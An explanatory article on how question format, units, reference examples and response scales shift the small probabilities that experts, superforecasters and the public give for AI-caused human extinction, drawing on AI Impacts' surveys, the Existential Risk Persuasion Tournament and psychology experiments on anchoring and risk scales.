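# How question format affects small probabilities given for AI catastrophe

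## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are asked for and recorded

Since 2016, researchers have asked AI specialists, forecasters and members of the public for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. Many of the answers are small, ranging from 10% to far below 1%. A person's answer depends partly on the elicitation format, meaning how researchers ask for the probability and how the respondent enters it. The format includes the unit (a percentage or a "1-in-X" chance), any answer options or examples shown, and anything the question holds fixed, such as a date.

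Question format can affect any survey answer, but an error of a given size matters more when the probability is small. A drop of five percentage points from 50% to 45% would hardly alter a decision, while the same drop would reduce an answer of 5% to zero.

### The main surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) goes to researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for 2024. Respondents give the chance of catastrophe as a percentage.

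AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or a comparable loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size.)

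In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject experts and superforecasters gave their probabilities of catastrophe in percent. The institute had selected the superforecasters for their accurate records on short-range questions. It also surveyed college graduates outside the tournament, some of whom answered in the 1-in-X format after seeing examples of rare events. Those who used this format gave estimates for AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reported the 2023 ESPAI.

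The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its questions concern specific, measurable developments, so the institute can check the forecasts over time. In late spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg article republished by the Greek site Insider.gr, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That event is much broader than extinction, so its probability should be higher whatever the question format.

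### Belief, answer and published figure

Two steps separate what a respondent believes from the figure that a newspaper prints, and the number can change at each.

A researcher may think only that a catastrophe is unlikely but cannot be ruled out, and may settle on a number when the answer box appears. Even someone with a definite number in mind may write a different one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology gives the example of a person whose real guess is 0.0001% but who assumes that the box calls for a whole number, and so would write 0% or 1%. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% entries stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that replacing them with the true values would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

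The research team edits the answers after respondents finish. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues changed "10%" to 10 and "<20" to 20. The second edit is harmless if the respondent meant a number near 20, but the same rule would change "<1" to 1 even if the respondent meant a far smaller chance. Some people wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a number of years, and the team entered 100,000,000 after finding that the size of the substitute number did not affect the analysis. Another 196 participants gave lower probabilities for longer periods. The chance that something will have happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later, so the team treated these answers as errors and removed them.

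The team then chooses how to summarize the answers. For the general extinction question in 2023, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a journalist could report either "one in twenty" or "about one in six".

### Percent, 1-in-X and odds

In the percent format, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 100. In the 1-in-X format, the respondent fills in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance", so a larger X means a smaller probability. Dividing 100 by the answer in one format gives the answer in the other.

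Odds, in the strict sense, are the probability *p* that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A 1-in-X chance has odds of 1 to (X − 1). A 5% chance, or 1 in 20, therefore has odds of 1 to 19, meaning that the event happens once for every 19 times it does not.

| Percent | 1-in-X | Strict odds (for to against) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 |
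| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 |
| 0.38% | about 1 in 263 | about 1 to 262 |
| about 0.00033% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 to 299,999 |
| about 0.0000033% | 1 in 30 million | 1 to 29,999,999 |

People who write about AI risk usually mean 1-in-X when they say "odds". For example, Grace and colleagues say the XPT's college graduates saw "example odds", and the example AI Impacts gives is a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Strictly, a 1-in-X chance is odds of 1 to X − 1. The difference is negligible for the small probabilities at the bottom of the table, but it would matter at the top, because odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third, while a 1-in-2 chance is one half.

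The percent and 1-in-X formats describe the same quantities, but they make different answers easy to write. To enter a probability near 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent has to type a decimal point and six digits after it, whereas the 1-in-X format takes a whole number. However, no finite X gives a probability of exactly zero.

### Open answers and response options

A question with an open numerical answer lets respondents enter any number. One example is the general ESPAI question, which Grace and colleagues print in full. Respondents state how likely they think it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is "similarly permanent and severe".

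Other questions have response options, which are fixed answers or ranges that the respondent must choose from. For example, the 2016 ESPAI, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked whether the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and technological progress becomes much faster, is broadly correct. Respondents chose one of five ranges, from "quite likely" (81–100%) down to "quite unlikely" (0–20%), and 26% chose the lowest. If the survey had used these ranges for extinction, a person who believed the probability was 15% and a person who believed it was 1 in 30 million would have ticked the same box.

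The 2016 survey also used a design between the two. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst outcome was 5%. They could enter any number, but the researchers had chosen the categories, and judged probabilities tend to change with the number of categories (partition dependence). AI Impacts reports that nearly every respondent in the 2023 round answered both this question and one about extinction or disempowerment.

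A question can also include reference events, such as death by lightning, with their stated probabilities for comparison. These give inexperienced respondents some sense of scale, but they may also cause anchoring, where answers shift towards a number the respondent has just seen or considered. If a survey introduces reference events and the 1-in-X format together, researchers cannot tell which of the two changed the answers by comparing them with answers to a plain percent question.

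### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A researcher asking when something will happen must specify either a time or a probability and ask respondents for the other. Specifying the time is called the fixed-years framing, and specifying the probability is called the fixed-probabilities framing.

ESPAI asks both fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In simplified wording, the fixed-years question is "How likely is it that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible within the next 10 years?", repeated for 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probabilities question, also simplified, is "In how many years will there be a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence is feasible?", repeated for 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each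 respondent to one framing and used it throughout.

A person with complete and consistent beliefs would give the same curve whether asked for probabilities or for dates. Someone who says the chance is 10% within 15 years should also answer "15 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 10%.

ESPAI does not apply these two framings to catastrophe. Only one of its three extinction questions specifies a period, the next 100 years. ESPAI has never asked respondents when the chance of extinction will reach 10%, which would be an awkward question for anyone who thinks it never will. The survey's evidence on the two framings therefore comes from questions about technical milestones, and how it applies to catastrophe has to be inferred.

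### Means and medians across formats

Suppose two people estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and one answers 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 30 million. In percent, the answers are 5% and about 0.0000033%, and their mean is about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. But if a researcher records the same answers as "1 in X" and averages the X values, the result is (20 + 30,000,000)/2, or about 15 million. A 1-in-15-million chance is about 375,000 times smaller than 2.5%.

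Unless all the answers are identical, averaging the X values from "1 in X" answers gives a smaller probability than averaging the same answers as percentages. Large probabilities dominate a mean of percentages, and tiny ones add almost nothing to it. But X is one divided by the probability, so a tiny probability has an enormous X and can dominate a mean of X values. Converting every answer into the same unit before averaging fixes this, and a reader who sees a mean from a 1-in-X survey needs to know whether the researchers did so.

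Medians mostly avoid this problem. Converting the answers from one format to the other reverses their order, but the middle answer stays in the middle. If a third person answers 1 in 1,000, the median of the three is 1 in 1,000 in one format and 0.1% in the other, which are the same probability. The medians match exactly when the number of answers is odd. When it is even, the usual practice is to average the two middle answers, which brings back the problem with means on a small scale. The problem disappears when those two answers are equal, as often happens in a large survey, and is worst in the two-person example, where the median is the same as the mean.

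Reporting the median can hide or exaggerate changes in opinion, however, because respondents favour round numbers (heaping). The median of a large survey therefore tends to stay on one round number and then jump to the next. On the general ESPAI question, the median doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio also gives figures for all three versions of the extinction question combined. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have dropped below 10%.

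### Answers that move and answers that are wrong

Researchers can test whether a format changes answers by running a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance, so a difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the versions.

ESPAI randomly assigns respondents to different versions of its extinction question, which differ in content rather than unit. One version asks about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general. Another asks about the same outcome when it results from human inability to control advanced AI systems. The second event is narrower, since people could also cause the outcome with AI they do control, so it cannot be more probable than the first. Yet in the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues, respondents gave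 the narrower event higher probabilities, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2% and a median of 10% against 5%. The gap between the means is more than twice its standard error, so chance differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation. The mention of lost control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind, or respondents may have taken the loss of control as given.

Whatever the cause, the two groups' answers cannot both be right as estimates for the whole population. The experiment does not show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low. The same is true when percent and 1-in-X questions produce different answers about the same event.

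To tell which answer is wrong, we need a known true value to compare it with. Estimates of the yearly risk of death by lightning can be checked against records of deaths, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and even waiting would settle little. Suppose one person says 5% by 2100, another says 1 in 30 million, and humanity reaches 2100 unharmed. The first person gave that outcome a 95% chance and the second nearly 100%, so the evidence would favour the second by only about 1.05 to 1. AI Impacts similarly points out that even if other researchers got the same very low answers as the XPT did from college graduates, it would remain an open question whether those answers were more reliable than the ordinary ones.

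## Percent against 1-in-X answers on human extinction

The XPT's public survey appears to be the only published study that asked people for the probability of AI-caused extinction both in percent and in the 1-in-X format. The median answer was 600,000 times lower in the 1-in-X format, but the unit may account for only part of the drop.

### The survey and its follow-up

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most were from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The graduates answered some of the tournament's questions and gave their probabilities in percent. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

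In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained why his team then went back to the same people. He said that respondents who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His team thought that comparisons with known probabilities might help.

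In the follow-up, the team first showed respondents ten reference events, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of a given risk by filling in X in "1-in-X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percent | Median in 1-in-X, after the examples | Percent median divided by 1-in-X median |
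|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are close to a million. Answers in the follow-up were also much lower for catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

A gap this wide would change almost any decision that depended on the number. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, compared with about 270 for a 1-in-30-million chance.

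Judging by the medians, the format had much less effect on how large a part of the extinction risk people attributed to AI. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes together when people answered in percent, and half when they answered in the 1-in-X format.

### How many people changed their answers

The medians differ by a factor of 600,000, but this does not establish that a typical respondent lowered their estimate by that much. Suppose 101 people answer the question about AI, and 49 of them write 1% while 52 write 2%, so the median is 2%. In the follow-up, the 49 who wrote 1% and two of the others write 1 in 30 million, while the remaining 50 stay at 2%. The median is now 1 in 30 million, although 50 of the 101 people did not change their answer.

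In this example, most of the people who changed their answers had written 1% in the first round. They may have rounded a tiny fraction of a percent to a whole number, as AI Impacts suspects many ESPAI respondents did. If so, the 1-in-X format would have let them state a belief they already held. Someone who really thought the chance was 2% and then wrote 1 in 30 million would have changed their belief or never had a firm one. A researcher would have to compare each person's two answers to find out how common each kind of respondent was.

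Karger did not say how many of the 912 took part again. Dropout could explain some of the difference, but is unlikely to explain a change this large on its own.

The medians show that at least half of the respondents in the follow-up thought AI-caused extinction was less likely than a newborn becoming president, the 1-in-10-million example. They were therefore not just copying that example, though they may have copied a rarer one from the list.

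### Other answers from the same survey

Williams reports that the college graduates also predicted the year of human extinction, with a median answer of 2500. If they meant the year by which extinction is as likely as not, and if the risk is the same every year, this implies a chance of about 11% by 2100. That is about twice the 5% they gave when answering in percent, and more than a million times the 1 in 15 million they gave in the follow-up. At a risk of 1 in 15 million by 2100, the chance of extinction would take about 800 million years to reach 50%.

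Another question in the survey casts doubt on all the answers, including the percent answers that this might seem to favour. The median prediction for the number of people yet to be born was 9 billion. About 130 million babies are born each year, so humanity would reach that number in around 70 years, long before 2500. Williams calls the prediction overly pessimistic even for people who expect extinction in 2500. The institute did not ask the graduates for their reasons. One reader of her summary suggested that people heard the word "extinction", imagined a scenario or two and wrote down the year in which it might happen, without thinking about probabilities.

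Medians from different questions need not be fully consistent, because the median respondent may be different for each question. But these medians are far enough apart to suggest that many respondents had no settled view of humanity's future that they could express equally well as a percentage, a date or a number of births.

### Three changes at once

The institute changed three things between the two rounds: the unit, the examples and the occasion. Any of them could have lowered the answers.

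One argument that the unit affects answers is that people usually see percentages and 1-in-X odds in different settings. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post introducing the tournament's results, noted that we hear "one in a million" about lotteries. Percentages are more common for events such as elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. The commenter added that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a 1-in-1,000 chance feels high, although they are equal. On this view, some people want to say that AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and they choose a number that conveys this in the unit they are given.

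Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of a percentage used this way. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and then, by Karger's account, put the chance at about 15%. If an optimist can answer 15%, a respondent who writes 2% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

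Respondents were able to enter very small numbers in the percent box, however. When the institute asked about AI-caused extinction, the public's median was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, by 2030 and 1% by 2050. Since the same people typed several decimal places when they thought an answer needed them, the effort of entering a smaller number is a less likely explanation for the 2% they gave for 2100.

Karger's team surveyed the public again after removing the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. This is more direct evidence that the examples mattered. These people's answers depended on where the list stopped, so they cannot have been precise estimates of the risk from AI. Karger thought that these respondents might be badly miscalibrated, meaning that their probabilities do not match how often things happen, or might just be trying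 to say that the risk is very low. He gave no medians for this round, so we cannot tell how much of the original drop the examples could explain.

Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger said his team did not yet know whether such examples help on average.

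Rodriguez could use the lightning figure because she had some idea of how stings and lightning compare. For a respondent asked about AI, the same figure shows how small a 1-in-300,000 chance is, but gives no reason to think that extinction is more or less likely than that. A respondent whose answer moves towards the example anyway is anchoring, an effect psychologists have studied in the laboratory with quantities whose true values they know.

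Lastly, the respondents were answering for the second time. They had had longer to think and may have wondered why the researchers were asking again. A list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents could suggest that the researchers thought the first answers were too high, and some respondents may have lowered theirs to oblige. The study had no group that answered in the 1-in-X format first.

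### An experiment that would separate the causes

A split-ballot experiment could separate the effect of the unit from the effect of the examples. It would need six groups, one for each combination of unit (percent or 1-in-X) and examples (none, rare or common). Each respondent would answer only once. The institute's two rounds correspond to two of these combinations, and a commenter on its announcement proposed two more.

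| | No examples | Examples as rare as 1 in 10 million | Examples no rarer than 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percent** | The institute's original survey | Proposed by a commenter | Needed to complete the design |
| **1-in-X** | Needed to complete the design | The institute's follow-up | Proposed by a commenter |

The commenter suspected that the examples mattered more than the unit, and suggested a test to separate the two effects. One group would see the institute's rare events as percentages, such as death by lightning (0.0003%) and becoming president (0.00001%). The other would see only fairly common events in the 1-in-X format, such as rolling a five with a fair die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The percent group should give lower answers than the 1-in-X group if the examples have the larger effect, and higher answers if the unit does.

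This two-group version would be cheap to run, but it could mislead. If the unit and the examples had equally strong effects, those effects would cancel out. Both groups would then give similar answers, as though neither the unit nor the examples had any effect.

The full design avoids this problem. Researchers could measure the effect of the unit by comparing the two groups that saw no examples, and the effect of rare examples by comparing groups that used the same unit but differed in whether they saw those examples. Suppose the unit alone made the median 600 times lower and the examples alone made it 1,000 times lower. If the two worked independently, together they would make it 600,000 times lower, which is the drop the institute found for AI. A larger combined drop would mean that each strengthened the other. That could happen if people find it easier to use a list of "1 in X" examples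 when they have to answer in the same form.

Researchers could measure the effect of asking again later by giving a seventh group the plain percent question twice, a few weeks apart. If that group's median also fell, format would not explain all of the institute's result.

The complete experiment could also show how easily the answers change. If a list of rare events made the percent answers thousands of times lower, and a list of common events raised the 1-in-X answers by the same factor, neither set of answers would reliably show what the public believes.

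### Whether experts would move too

Newspapers and policymakers give more attention to experts than to the public, so the dispute over the follow-up has mostly been about the experts. The XPT had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The table shows both groups' final medians beside the public's medians.

| Group and format | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
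| Experts, percent | 6% | 3% (about 1 in 33) |
| Public, percent | 5% | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Superforecasters, percent | 1% | 0.38% (about 1 in 263) |
| Public, 1-in-X after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The AI figure in the experts' row comes from AI specialists. In percent, the public's median for AI extinction was about five times the superforecasters' median. The public's median in the follow-up was about 114,000 times lower than that same superforecasters' median. The public therefore seems either more worried about AI than superforecasters or hardly worried at all, depending on which round we use.

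Critics suspect that experts would also give lower figures if the format changed. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether high estimates of AI risk were just a product of anchoring, with percentages drawing people towards numbers between 1 and 99. People often cite a median expert estimate of a few percent as a reason to take AI risk seriously, and the commenter wondered whether a different question would have produced a median of 1 in 50,000.

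An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the team had thought about many framing effects when it designed the tournament but had not spent much time on this one, and that the size of the effect on the public surprised them. The employee still expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, reasoning that most of the experts already had considered views on the subject, so the question would influence them less. Superforecasters, the employee added, should be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public, and so less likely to be misled by a change of unit.

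The critic accepted that the effect would probably be smaller than six orders of magnitude, but said it could still be three orders for superforecasters and four for experts without contradicting anything the employee had said. Applied to the medians in the table, those drops would give about 1 in 263,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 333,000 for experts. The experts' median would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters', although it was about eight times higher in percent. These drops are hypothetical, but a format effect could change the tournament's main finding about AI, that the experts were much more worried than the superforecasters.

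The experts' prior views also give only limited protection against the effect of format. A person with a settled estimate of 5% would probably give about the same answer in either format, but may have arrived at that estimate after years of reading other people's percentages. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members often discuss the risk of extinction from AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material for the AI question also listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. According to another forum commenter, four of them were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. In effect, the experts had a list of examples too, but theirs consisted of other people's guesses about AI, mostly in whole percentages.

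The superforecasters received the same material and still gave a median of 0.38%, so the list cannot have determined the answers. The commenter thought this was because superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, but they may have found the arguments for high risk less convincing. Some of them did discount the earlier estimates. Karger recalled an expert relying on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, and a superforecaster replying that this was only one philosopher's opinion. Anchors can also hold answers down. One participant, who put the chance of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's figure as the most extreme respectable view and been unwilling to go above it.

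There is better evidence that the percent format did not keep superforecasters from giving small probabilities. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. For 2100, their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of zero. People who can give such small percentages should have less need of the 1-in-X format. This makes the employee's prediction more plausible for superforecasters, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a list of rare events.

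Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where events with a probability of 1 in a million hardly ever come up, so their record of accuracy is limited evidence of how well they judge such probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that the superforecasters and the experts performed equally well overall. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure on the basis of general skill, but it does not show which group judges very small probabilities better.

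Discussion changed the participants' estimates far less than the follow-up changed the public's. The tournament lasted about four months and offered cash prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' median probability of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3% over that time, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and that news about AI might account for some of the change. The participants' resistance to argument may mean that a new format would also have little effect on them, but arguments and formats could influence people in quite different ways.

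### The missing replication

In the same September 2024 interview, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the reference events on experts or superforecasters. Nobody appears to have published such a test since, or to have repeated the original comparison with another sample of the public. The institute did list better ways of asking about small probabilities as a topic for future research.

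A separate survey of 395 people in the United States, which also used percentages, found a median of 5% for human extinction within 100 years. The XPT's public median for extinction by 2100 was also 5%, so that figure was probably not peculiar to one group of college graduates. The 1-in-X medians, however, come from a single study.

Another pair of surveys, by the research group Rethink Priorities, asked Americans about human extinction from AI in two formats. The first used a verbal scale, and an estimated 66% thought extinction "not at all likely" within ten years. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* later asked for a percentage, but also changed the period to the years up to 2100. A longer period should raise the answers in any format, so the two surveys do not show how asking for a percentage affected them.

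The tournament's organizers published a journal version of their results, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They do not mention the public survey in the abstract, although they acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can anticipate rare or unprecedented events. They also suggest a reason, unrelated to question format, for high expert estimates. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and the organizers think people may look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being proved wrong.

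The confidence intervals in the tournament's results do not account for the effect of how the question was asked. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the superforecasters' 95% interval was only about twice the lower end. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explained, the interval is for the median answer that people of this kind would give. It covers chance variation in who took part and assumes that everyone gets the same question. Among the public, asking the question differently changed the corresponding median by a factor of 750,000. Karger advises anyone who uses such forecasts in a model to add more uncertainty, because the numbers may reflect how researchers asked for them as well as what people believed.

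## Laboratory experiments on number formats and comparison values

The XPT follow-up changed the unit and the examples together, so it cannot show the effect of either alone. Psychologists have done more to separate the effects of units, scales and comparison figures in experiments on other risks, including lightning, disease and violence by psychiatric patients. None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying their results to AI catastrophe is an inference. However, many of the risks have official statistics, so the experimenters could often check which format produced more accurate answers.

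### How far a stated number moves other estimates

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number in front of them, adjust it towards what seems right, and stop too soon.

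The anchors in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) were more like the XPT's examples, because they were true figures about other risks. The team asked 74 people, recruited through a student newspaper, to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. It told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were close to the official statistics.

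| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Estimate after the motor vehicle figure | Estimate after the electrocution figure | First estimate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 | 44 | 5.4 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 | 2.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 | 2.3 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 | 1.1 |

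The estimates in the table are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very large answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that the group with the higher figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. The two stated tolls differed by a factor of 50, but the groups' estimates for a typical cause differed by a factor of about two. The gap was wider for the rarest causes, those that killed fewer than 20 people a year, where the higher figure made estimates 2.4 to 5.4 times larger.

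The lower figure led to better answers about rare causes and worse answers about some common ones. Both groups greatly overestimated deaths from botulism and greatly underestimated deaths from stroke, so the group given the lower figure was closer on botulism and the other group was closer on stroke. Likewise, showing people a list of rare events will improve their estimates of AI risk only if the true risk is small, which is disputed.

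Anchoring of this strength would explain little of the XPT result. The largest shift in the experiment was about fivefold, for anchors 50 times apart. Making an answer 600,000 times lower would take about eight such shifts in a row, which would require anchors tens of trillions of times apart. In the XPT's list, a newborn becoming president is only 5 million times less likely than a coin landing tails. Anchors may have a stronger effect on people who know nothing about the true figure, but the experiment cannot show how much stronger.

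Small numbers can also lower people's judgements of likelihood when they already have the correct figure. Karmarkar (2022) reports 13 experiments on outcomes that could happen in several ways. People thought an outcome was less likely after they learned the probability of its happening in each way, even though the experimenters had told them the total probability. A survey that gave respondents a small probability for each of several routes to AI catastrophe might lower their answers in the same way.

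### Scales with more room for small probabilities

Anchoring experiments change the numbers people see before they answer, while other experiments change the numbers they choose from. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, gave 191 people, mostly students, 32 descriptions of patients with a mental illness. For each patient, participants gave the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years, and said whether they would call the patient dangerous and whether the patient should be hospitalized, by force if necessary.

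Half of the students chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The others had five extra options below 10%, the smallest of which was "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and their highest option was "greater than 40%".

| | Scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 | Scale with extra small options |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Share of answers at 10% or below | 11% | 68% |
| Patients judged dangerous | 37% | 31% |
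| Patients judged to need coercion | 49% | 40% |
| Typical probability at which a patient became "dangerous" | 60% | 20% |

The mean probability fell by almost three quarters, but the students called nearly as many patients dangerous. They also put the patients in almost the same order of risk, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups' averages, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On both scales, a typical student began to call patients dangerous about 60% of the way up, as the last row of the table shows. The students seem to have used the position of their mark to show how worried they were, whatever number was printed there.

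This experiment changed both ends of the scale. Removing the options above 40% would by itself lower the mean, because nobody could answer 80%. But someone who thinks the chance is 50% has no reason to choose 5% just because the higher options are missing, so their removal cannot directly account for the sixfold rise in answers of 10% or below.

Slovic and Monahan found the same effect among clinicians who assess offenders and patients for the courts. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor then repeated the test with summaries of real cases (*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, 2000). They asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. The clinicians again gave lower probabilities when the scale had more room for small ones. Neither teaching them how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies,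 such as 10 patients out of 100, removed the effect.

If the same happens with questions about AI, two surveys of equally worried people could produce medians of 5% and 0.1%. Asking respondents what governments should do about the risk might then measure their views more consistently than asking for a probability.

Medical researchers designed a "magnifier" scale for very small probabilities to reduce people's inflated answers about rare health events (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005, *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*). The scale has a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part between 0% and 1%. Inside the glass the scale is logarithmic, so the step from 1% to 0.1% takes up as much space as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%.

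The magnifier scale's designers had 207 people estimate the chances of six events on that scale, on two ordinary scales and in the 1-in-X format. The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary scale and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier. The lower estimate is clearly better, since most people would know several sets of sextuplets if one person in 100 had them. The magnifier did not change answers about common events, such as catching a cold in the next year.

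The 1-in-X format did worst in every respect. Its answers agreed least with the same people's rankings of the events, changed most when people answered again two weeks later, and were more often missing or wrong. It is therefore a poor way to ask people for tiny probabilities, at least without examples or practice. But the test is less informative about the open percent box that most AI surveys use, where people can type values like 0.001% that they couldn't mark on an ordinary printed line.

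### Percentages and ratios for the same disease

In another experiment, psychologists asked 158 people how deadly each of 20 conditions was, using four mathematically equivalent wordings. One group estimated how many people would die out of every 100,000 who had the condition. Another group answered with a ratio, estimating how many people survived for each one who died. Someone who answers 99 is giving a 1-in-100 chance of death, so this format is almost the same as 1-in-X. Here are some of the answers, converted to deaths per 100,000.

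| Condition | Actual deaths per 100,000 | Estimate, asked for deaths per 100,000 | Estimate, asked for survivors per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dental problems | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Influenza | 6 | 393 | 26 |
| Injury in a car accident | 2,500 | 6,195 | 31 |
| Cancer | 37,500 | 10,889 | 160 |

The survivors-per-death question produced lower probabilities for all 20 conditions. Answers were about 11 times lower for a typical condition and 200 times lower for car accidents. This group saw no rare events for comparison, so the form of the question alone can lower answers substantially.

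Asking people to think about survivors does not seem to explain the result. A third group was told how many people died of each condition and estimated the total number of survivors, and its answers implied the highest death rates of any group. A reluctance to write large numbers does not explain the result either. Writing 100 survivors per death instead of 10,000 would make death look more likely, but the group that gave survivors per death made it look less likely.

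The individual answers in that group were also the least accurate, off by an average factor of 33, compared with about 11 when people estimated deaths per 100,000. The respondents disagreed more than the other groups about which conditions were the most dangerous. They also hardly distinguished between very different risks. The true death rates ranged from 1 to 37,500 per 100,000, while the group's average estimates ranged only from 2 to 188.

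Even so, the survivors-per-death question gave more accurate averages for the three least deadly conditions, because people usually overestimated those. As with the lower anchor, a format that lowers every answer looks accurate only when the true probability is tiny. A researcher would therefore need to know roughly how likely AI catastrophe is before using such results to choose a format for asking about it.

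### How people read a stated risk

In the best-known research on the 1-in-X format, experimenters state a probability and people say how large it seems. Survey respondents have to produce a probability themselves, so these studies test a different task.

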